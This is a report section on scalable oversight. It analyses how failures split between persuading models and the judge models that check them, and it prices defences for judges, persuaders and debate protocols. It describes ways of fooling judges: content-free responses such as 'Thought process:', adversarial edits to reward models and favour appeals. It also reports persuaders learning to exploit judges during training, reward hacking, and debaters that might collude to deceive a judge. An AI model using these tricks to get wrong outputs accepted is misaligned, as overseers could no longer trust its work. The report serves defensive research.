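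The same principle explains why people blame a fire on the match and not on the oxygen. Lu and Bourrat (2022), in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, model a fire that needs both. Striking a match raises the probability of fire by the probability that oxygen is present, which is close to 1. Adding oxygen raises it by the probability that someone strikes a match, which is small. So the rarer condition has the larger effect. Similarly, the argument seems to be the cause of an oversight failure if nearly every judge would fall for a good misleading one, while the judge seems to be the cause if such arguments are everywhere and few judges fall for them.

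### When a failure needs both parties

Lewontin writes that if two men lay bricks for a wall, we can fairly compare their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man lays the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, he writes, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by the volumes of brick and mortar.

In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, Sober (2010) begins by asking whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. The answer follows from the details of that one particle, because classical physics has a separate law for each force and the forces add. A variance share, by contrast, changes when other agents join the experiment, so it can't be a fact about a single failure.

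The effects of persuader strength and judge susceptibility often multiply, so there is no single way to divide the result between them. Suppose a careful judge accepts 10 percent of a weak persuader's wrong answers. A strong persuader doubles that rate and a careless judge triples it, so together they raise it to 60 percent. The change in persuader accounts for 10 of the 50 extra points if we make it first, and 30 if we make it second.

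| Order of change | Points due to persuader | Points due to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader first (10 → 20 → 60) | 10 | 40 |
| Judge first (10 → 30 → 60) | 30 | 20 |
| Average of the two | 20 | 30 |

Game theorists call this average over every possible order the Shapley value. This report used the same method earlier to divide failures between producing wrong answers and getting them accepted. Here too, the equal split of the points that appear only when both parties change (20 of the 50) is a convention, and no further experiment could show that it is correct.

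A developer can't use the average to predict what a repair would achieve, either. If the failure rate starts at 60 percent, replacing the strong persuader with the weak one lowers it by 30 points, and replacing the careless judge lowers it by 40. Those reductions add up to 70 points, but making both changes lowers the rate by only 50, because some failures would be prevented by either change alone.

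Epidemiologists know that the shares of cases attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) describes an invented group with 35 cases of disease, 21 of which need both smoking and asbestos. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases and removing asbestos would prevent 25. *The causal pie model* gives the example of a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a power grid and a power source. Each of the five is fully responsible for the light, which makes "500% causality".

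Variance shares involve a similar hidden average. When effects simply add, however, a share has a clear causal meaning. Lu and Bourrat show this with an invented population of plants in which the heritability of height is 60 percent. Giving every plant the same genotype would cut the variance in height by 60 percent, whichever genotype it was.

This does not hold in case C, where the failure rates are 10 and 20 percent with the careful judge and 20 and 70 percent with the careless one. Judges account for 41 percent of the variance, persuaders for 41 and the matchup for 18. If everyone used the careful judge, the variance would fall by 95 percent. If everyone used the careless one, it would rise by 14 percent, because the persuaders differ most in front of that judge. The average of those two changes is a fall of 41 percent, which equals the judges' share but is far from either change. Lu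 and Bourrat found the same in a second plant example, where the variance fell by 34 or 66 percent depending on the genotype and the share was 50 percent.

When two explanations overlap, the share of variance each one receives can also depend on the order in which they enter the model. Sadab and colleagues measured seven features of the requesters' messages, such as urgency and explicit requests for a dollar amount. Holder identity explained 46 percent of the variance when they entered it into their model first, and 32 percent when they entered it last, after the message features and the requester's identity. The share fell because giving also leads to more requests. Holder identity still ranks well ahead of the other factors in either order.

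### How the scale changes the shares

Shares also depend on how researchers score the outcome. When Sadab and colleagues scored the same games only by who won, instead of by how much money changed hands, the holders' share fell from 47 to 30 percent and the requesters' from 2 to 0.3 percent. The ratio of the holders' share to the requesters' rose from 23 to about 100.

The choice between percentage points and log odds matters in the same way. In the invented example below, the strong persuader quadruples the odds of failure for every judge.

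| Judge | Weak persuader | Strong persuader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very careful | 1% | 4% | 3 points |
| Middling | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Very careless | 96% | 99% | 3 points |

The large matchup effect in points vanishes in log odds, where the strong persuader's lead is the same with all three judges.

Testing only the extreme judges would also hide how much the persuaders differ, because one judge almost never fails and the other almost always does. An experimenter who tested only those two would attribute 0.1 percent of the variance to persuaders when measuring failure rates in percentage points, and about 3 percent when measuring in log odds. A developer could not tell from either figure that the middling judge's failure rate differs by 30 points between persuaders.

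An experimenter could predict that difference from the persuaders' lead in log odds only if the effects add on that scale, which needs checking.

### The average persuader and the one an overseer meets

A variance share gives every persuader in the sample equal weight. This suits a developer whose models make only honest mistakes, provided the sample resembles those models. It is much less suitable when the developer faces an attacker, because an attacker can try many persuaders and use the one that works.

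Suppose judge X accepts 20 percent of the wrong answers from each of ten persuaders, while judge Y accepts 10 percent from nine of them and 80 percent from the tenth. Y's average failure rate is slightly lower, at 17 percent compared with 20, and the difference between the judges' averages accounts for only 1 percent of the variance in acceptance rates. But for an overseer who faces the tenth persuader, choosing X instead of Y lowers the failure rate by 60 percentage points.

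Even when persuaders differ only a little, selecting the best of many can yield one who is noticeably stronger than average. If the amounts taken by requesters in general were normally distributed, with the donation tournament's standard deviation of about 5 points, the best of 100 requesters would take about 13 points more than the average requester, and the best of 1,000 about 16 points more.

A persuader trained for the task may not belong to that distribution. The training that raised a requester's take by 24 points used a small model and only 595 turns from other models' successful games. Training can also select for persuasion without an attacker, as it did in Wang's experiments.

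Sadab and colleagues suggest that rephrasing a request helps an attacker little, but they tested only one change of appeal, which is quite different from searching for the most effective wording.

### What a developer can learn from a share

Lewontin ended by urging geneticists to "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities". That advice seems too harsh for crossed experiments with language models.

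Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, defends a causal reading of heritability within the population studied. A relationship can be causal there even if it doesn't hold elsewhere, and Egeland points out that medicine and psychology depend on such findings. For example, we know that sugar consumption contributes to diabetes without having tested it in every environment. Further experiments are needed to find out how far a result carries over.

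Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, also accepts that a local result can be causal, but is more doubtful that it extends to other conditions. Without evidence that effects are additive, a researcher would have to know that the new conditions closely resemble the old ones, and small differences may matter a great deal. This caution seems right for model judges, whose susceptibility can change with a reasoning setting or with whether they see their own earlier verdict.

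Egeland also draws only a modest conclusion, that a heritability above zero makes it more likely that genes play some causal role. In oversight, nobody doubts that the persuader and the judge both play a role, so this defence doesn't justify the step from explaining most of the variance to causing most of the failures.

Crossed experiments avoid one serious problem with heritability. Egeland discusses a thought experiment in which a society denies schooling to children with red hair. Genes for red hair would then predict low test scores, and variance caused by discrimination would be counted as genetic. In a crossed experiment, every judge faces the same persuaders, so no judge looks bad merely because it had the hardest opponents. Records from real deployments lack this protection. If a company assigned its cheapest monitors to its weakest models, those monitors would look better than they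 are.

A share from a crossed experiment is therefore informative about the agents that took part, because it measures how much of the spread in their results goes with the identity of the judge. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* makes a similar case for studying differences between fires. A single fire needs fuel, oxygen and ignition equally, but a city administrator can still learn from past fires which risk factors, such as overloaded wiring, to tackle first. Likewise, if a company has to give one of the fifteen models a budget to guard and can't control who will ask for money, it learns from the tournament that the choice of model matters a lot.

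To make that choice, though, the company needs each model's average loss, not the share. It also needs to know which replacements are available, as an example from Northcott shows. In his invented data on plant height, fertilizer has a sum of squares of 5,400 and breed has 150, matching judges and persuaders respectively in the worked table. If a farmer can afford either a large improvement in fertilizer or a small one in breed, fertilizer adds 7.5 units of height and breed adds 2.5. If the options are a small improvement in fertilizer or a large one in breed, fertilizer adds 3 units and breed adds 5. The shares are the same in both cases, but the farmer should buy fertilizer in the first and a new breed in the second.

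### What to report beside the share

A share is a relative figure. *Disease proportions attributable to environment* warns that a factor with a small share of a common disease may cause more illness than a factor with a large share of a rare one. A persuader share of 3 percent could likewise represent differences of 10 points, as in the worked table, while a share of 90 percent could represent differences of half a point between failure rates that are all close to 1 percent. Four further results would let a reader judge what a share means:

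- The average failure rate for each persuader and each judge, in percentage points, with the range on each side. In the donation tournament, the averages spanned 84 points for holders and 25 for requesters when each pairing counted equally. That is a ratio of about 3, compared with 23 for the variance shares.
- Each judge's failure rate on the same wrong answers with no argument at all. Without it, a reader can see how much persuaders differ but not how much harm they do together.
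- The scale, and whether the shares, matchup effects and rankings hold on another one. A matchup effect that disappears in log odds may reflect only floors and ceilings.
- The worst pair, with a fresh set of games to confirm it. Each of the 210 pairings in the donation tournament met only four or six times, and results varied by about 22 points from game to game. A pair's average could therefore easily be 10 points off, and the highest average of 210 probably owes a good deal to luck.

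## Which side to strengthen

In the logistic model introduced with crossed designs,

failure rate = s(strength − resistance)

where s turns log odds into a probability. If the persuader has strength 2 and the judge has resistance 1, the log odds are 1 and the judge accepts 73 percent of the wrong outputs. Taking one unit from the persuader's strength lowers the rate to 50 percent, and adding one unit to the judge's resistance does exactly the same. It makes no difference whether judges account for 97 percent of the variance in some larger group of agents or for 3 percent, because only this persuader and this judge appear in the formula.

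A small improvement on either side lowers the failure rate, p, by p(1 − p) per unit. That is 25 percentage points per unit at a failure rate of 50 percent and 9 points at 10 percent. Progress therefore slows as failures become rare.

The choice depends on how large a gain each measure produces, what it costs and how the other side responds. Variance shares help a little in estimating the gain. When the available judges differ widely, as in the donation tournament, a developer can probably gain a lot of resistance by choosing a different judge. But the shares don't show how much training could change the persuader or the judge.

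### An example with costs

Suppose the developer can train the judge for $30,000, which adds 1.5 units of resistance, or retrain the persuader for $50,000, which removes 1 unit of strength. Suppose also that the persuader later continues its ordinary training with the judge's verdicts as its reward. If the judge is new, the persuader learns its weaknesses and gains 1.2 units. If the developer has retrained the persuader, the change lasts. (All these figures are invented.)

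| | Train the judge | Retrain the persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Units gained at first | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Failure rate at first | 38% | 50% |
| Units left after the response | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Failure rate after the response | 67% | 50% |
| Cost per lasting unit | $100,000 | $50,000 |

Training the judge is the better purchase at first but becomes the worse one once the persuader responds. If the persuader gained only 0.2 units by responding, training the judge would still be the better purchase, at about $23,000 per lasting unit.

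Either measure can also make the judge accept fewer right outputs. If the judge used to accept 95 percent of them and its extra 1.5 units apply to everything it reads, it now accepts 81 percent. Making the persuader less convincing in general also weakens its arguments for right outputs, and a one-unit reduction lowers the judge's acceptance of those outputs from 95 to 87 percent.

The formula leaves out one way to reduce failures, which is to make the persuader wrong less often. Halving its wrong outputs halves the failures without losing any right outputs. At a failure rate of 73 percent, a judge would need about 1.5 more units of resistance to achieve the same reduction.

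### Training both sides of the donation game

Sadab and colleagues trained models for both roles in their donation game, and the results give some idea of how much each side improves with similar effort.

The first experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive dialogues about charity, health, finance and other subjects. The assistant was always the persuader, so the model saw almost no examples of anyone declining a request. Before this training, it gave away 12.4 percent of its money as a holder against fourteen opponents. Afterwards, it gave away 83.5 percent to the same opponents, and its chance of giving something on the first turn rose from 14 to 71 percent.

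The training changed the model's ability to persuade much less than its resistance. As a requester, the fine-tuned model took 19.8 percent of the money, compared with about 18 percent for the original in the games where the original's connection worked. A company that trained a sales assistant this way could lose most of the model's resistance and gain very little persuasiveness. The company might not notice the loss, because the usual safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and asking for a donation isn't harmful. Sadab and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on dialogues that included refusals, so the lack of refusals is a likely but unproven cause of the collapse in resistance.

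The second experiment used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a stronger one. One copy of Qwen3-4B learned from 842 turns by Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4 in games where they played as holders and gave nothing. Another copy learned from 595 turns by two DeepSeek models that had succeeded as requesters. Both copies had the same training recipe.

The holder's losses fell from 94.8 to 1.0 percent after training, and the trained holder did better than the original in all 48 matched comparisons. The requester's takings rose from 43.6 to 68.0 percent after training, a gain of 24.4 points (95 percent interval 9 to 40). The requester result comes from the second of two runs. The first run used half as many games and a partly different pair of holders, and its 15-point gain could have been due to chance.

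The first section's table of games between trained and untrained versions can't be used to rank the two kinds of training, because the untrained holder already gave away 90.6 percent to the untrained requester.

Log odds have no ceiling, so they offer a rough way around this problem. Training the requester changed the log odds by about 1 unit against its own set of holders, and training the holder changed them by about 7.5. The second figure is very imprecise, since a loss of 1 percent rests on a few games. It also overstates the benefit of training the holder, because refusing everything is a perfect strategy in this game and is easy to imitate. No game penalised a holder for refusing a request it should have granted, whereas a judge that rejects everything is useless. The experiment also made the requester stronger, so it suggests what an attacker might gain from training, not how much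 strength a developer could remove.

### The case for strengthening the judge

An overseer can choose and train its own judge even when someone else controls the persuader. The debate results of Engels and colleagues suggest that a better judge may also help against untested persuaders.

Some training does carry over to new tricks. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that compare a response with a reference answer. Many accepted responses with no content, such as a single colon or the words "Thought process:". On one set of questions, Llama 3 70B accepted such responses 66 percent of the time on average, and GPT-4o 10 percent.

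The researchers trained two new judges on 160,000 graded answers plus 20,000 opening sentences from solutions, with each opening sentence labelled as wrong. On the same questions, these judges accepted the empty responses at most 0.1 percent of the time on average, although the added examples contained none of the test phrases. The smaller judge's agreement with human graders was 0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it hadn't simply become stricter.

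A judge trained on the 160,000 answers alone did equally well on those questions. The extra examples mattered more on a second set, where they reduced the judge's acceptance of blank responses from 11.5 to 0.1 percent. But blank responses contain no arguments, so this improvement may not extend to resisting persuasion.

Protection can also be limited to the kinds of attack used in training. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked reward models, which score responses during training. The attacker repeatedly edited a bad response to try to make it outscore a good one. After the reward model was trained on several kinds of attack, misspellings and similar edits succeeded 63 percent of the time, down from 93 percent. But the training did not include natural-looking word swaps suggested by another language model,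 and these still succeeded 97.0 percent of the time, down from 99.3 percent.

The attack that the reward model had not been trained against did become slower, taking 83 steps on average instead of 49, and the model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed (63.3 percent before and 62.9 after). Language models trained with the moderately hardened reward model also did better than those trained with the original, winning 46 percent of comparisons judged by Gemini 3 Flash and losing 40 to 43 percent. The gain is modest, but it was measured with a persuader that was free to adapt.

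Neither study tested sustained argument. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested it on six models, which answered yes-or-no questions and then faced up to four rounds of misleading messages written by GPT-4o. The study compared two defences, an instruction to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments" and fine-tuning on 400 cases in which models had given way. The table shows how often each model avoided switching from a right answer to a wrong one. The last column gives each fine-tuned model's accuracy before any persuasion.

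| Model | No defence | Instruction | Fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% | 94.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% | 91.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% | 92.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% | 92.1% |

The instruction takes almost no effort to add, yet it raised resistance by about 2.5 units for GPT-4o-mini, 1.5 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.1 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Fine-tuning added little to that gain for three models and did worse than the instruction for the other three. A developer should therefore try the instruction first, and can't assume that a defence will work on one judge because it worked on another. The gains also depended on the prompt. When the fine-tuned Mistral model had to state its confidence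 with each answer, its score dropped from 79.3 to 51.2 percent.

GPT-4o wrote the persuasive messages for both training and testing, so these results provide little evidence about resistance to a new persuader. The score also counts only how often a model abandons a right answer, so a model that never changed its answer would get 100 percent.

### What a stubborn judge costs

These defences risk making models stubborn. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested how often models adopt an answer when a user suggests it and when a credible source, such as a textbook or an expert, gives it. On half the questions, the model's initial answer was wrong and the suggested answer was correct. Claude Opus 5 followed the user only 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. But it also followed the credible source only 27 percent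 of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5.

A difference between two models might only mean that one is more confident in its answers, so Shapira and colleagues also applied defences against sycophancy to each model. The defences made models less willing to follow credible sources as well as users, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the leading models and 0.90 for the smaller open ones). When the researchers disabled a small set of weights that support sycophancy, models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

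Other results suggest that training can make a judge more resistant without making it stubborn, though apparently not with the simplest methods. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, with a user tentatively suggesting the right answer. Models fine-tuned to resist sycophancy accepted only 27 to 47 percent of these corrections. Those trained with the paper's own method, which rewards useful reasoning, accepted 65 to 80 percent and still resisted false suggestions well. Results from balanced training of the kind Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used support the same conclusion.

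In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao and colleagues found that telling models to look for unsupported claims and empty rhetoric in what they read made every model tested harder to mislead. They caution that the prompt can also suppress useful changes of mind, and that a persuader that adapts may get around it.

### The case for restraining the persuader

If a developer makes a persuader less misleading, every judge benefits, including careless ones. Adding more judges helps little, because model judges share many of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones, and in Kohli's panel the best judge did better than the panel as a whole.

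Judges share weaknesses to persuasion too. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), four model judges scored mathematical solutions on six sets of problems, with and without an added appeal to return a favour. The appeal raised the score in 23 of the 24 combinations of judge and problem set. Swapping one of these judges for another would hardly help, while a persuader that never makes such appeals can't exploit any of them. (A filter that removed the appeals would work as well, if it recognised them.)

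Training can also change a persuader's habits, sometimes by accident. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on harmless persuasive text raised its rate of unprompted persuasion attempts from 23 to 59 percent on conspiracy topics and from 25 to 33 percent on topics about undermining human control. These figures count attempts, not successes, but they suggest that choosing training data carefully is an easy way to restrain a persuader. Together with the collapse of the fine-tuned holder, they also suggest that training on persuasive dialogues can damage a model as both persuader and holder.

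Telling a persuader to behave well is much less reliable. In the debate training by Kenton and colleagues, some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws, while others were told to make the best possible case against the solution. Both groups earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution, and after training they were equally adversarial.

Training can also work in the developer's favour. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, it gradually learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because right answers earned more reward. But with a weakened judge, critics told to mislead kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing them, so training restrained the persuader only where the judge could tell true claims from false ones.

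Restraint is difficult on tasks without an answer key mainly because the developer needs a judge to decide which outputs to discourage. A weak judge therefore limits how well the persuader can learn to be honest. Restraint also does nothing about an attacker's persuader.

### The case for changing the protocol

Changing the protocol can reduce failures without retraining either party, and some changes take little effort. For example, the judge can write down its own answer first. This worked very well in Zhou's experiments because the judge could already solve the problems.

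For harder tasks, the best evidence comes from debate training, where a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The setup limited the critic's word count and added a round for the weakest judge. Several alternatives that Kenton and colleagues tried did no better than the judge alone. When the judge compared two solutions, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster. Making the solver set out its solution in numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. In preliminary runs, a critic with fixed weights didn't help either, so the critic apparently has to keep learning as the solver does. This makes training less efficient, because the learning rate had to be cut to a quarter for stability and only half of each batch trained the solver.

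Updating the judge during training is another way to keep up with the persuader. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes methods that do this but warns that the two models may converge on a form of cheating that is harder to detect.

A protocol that helps one judge may not help another. A critic is useful only if it spots wrong answers better than the judge does and the judge checks its claims. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both conditions before deployment. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate barely helped most model judges, and adding more judges didn't significantly help. When copies of the same model discussed a question, a minority judge with the right answer was more likely to abandon it than one with the wrong answer was to correct it. The reverse was true in more varied panels. Engels and colleagues raise a more basic worry that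 advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### From measurements to a decision

A developer with a particular persuader and judge in mind can combine the tests described so far in six steps.

1. **Fill in the crossed table.** Give every available persuader and judge the same wrong outputs to defend and assess, with several runs per pair, and include right outputs too. Use the row and column averages to compare parties, but look at the individual cell for the pair that will work together. If persuaders change rank from one judge to another, the averages will mislead.

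2. **Subtract the no-persuasion baseline.** On the ARC puzzles, silencing the defence would have saved about 30 points at most, because Opus 4.5 accepted many of the wrong answers without one. When most of the failures remain without an argument, start with a more able judge, a stricter threshold or a rule that the judge must answer first, or make the persuader wrong less often.

3. **Show the outputs to a fresh judge.** If acceptance rises for the original judge but not for an equally able, independent one, replace the original judge or stop training the persuader against it. If acceptance rises for both, more judges of the same kind will add little, so consider restraining the persuader or adding a critic. With an attacker's persuader, restraint isn't available and the choice is between the judge and the protocol.

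4. **Price the remaining measures.** Try each one on a small scale, express its effect in log odds and divide the cost by the units gained. Start with changes to instructions, which cost almost nothing to test.

5. **Check what happens to good arguments.** Measure how often the judge accepts right outputs and valid corrections after each change. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) offers a suitable kind of test, in which a user presses for one answer while the information provided supports another. It separates models that follow the evidence from those that follow the user or cling to their first answer. Drop any measure that lowers failures mainly by making the judge reject everything.

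6. **Let the persuader respond.** Train or search for a persuader against the changed system, measure the failure rate again, and choose the measure with the lowest cost per lasting unit. Repeat the test whenever either model changes. A full tournament may not be necessary each time, since in the donation game the responses to just twenty opening requests per holder were enough to rank the holders fairly well by their losses in other games.
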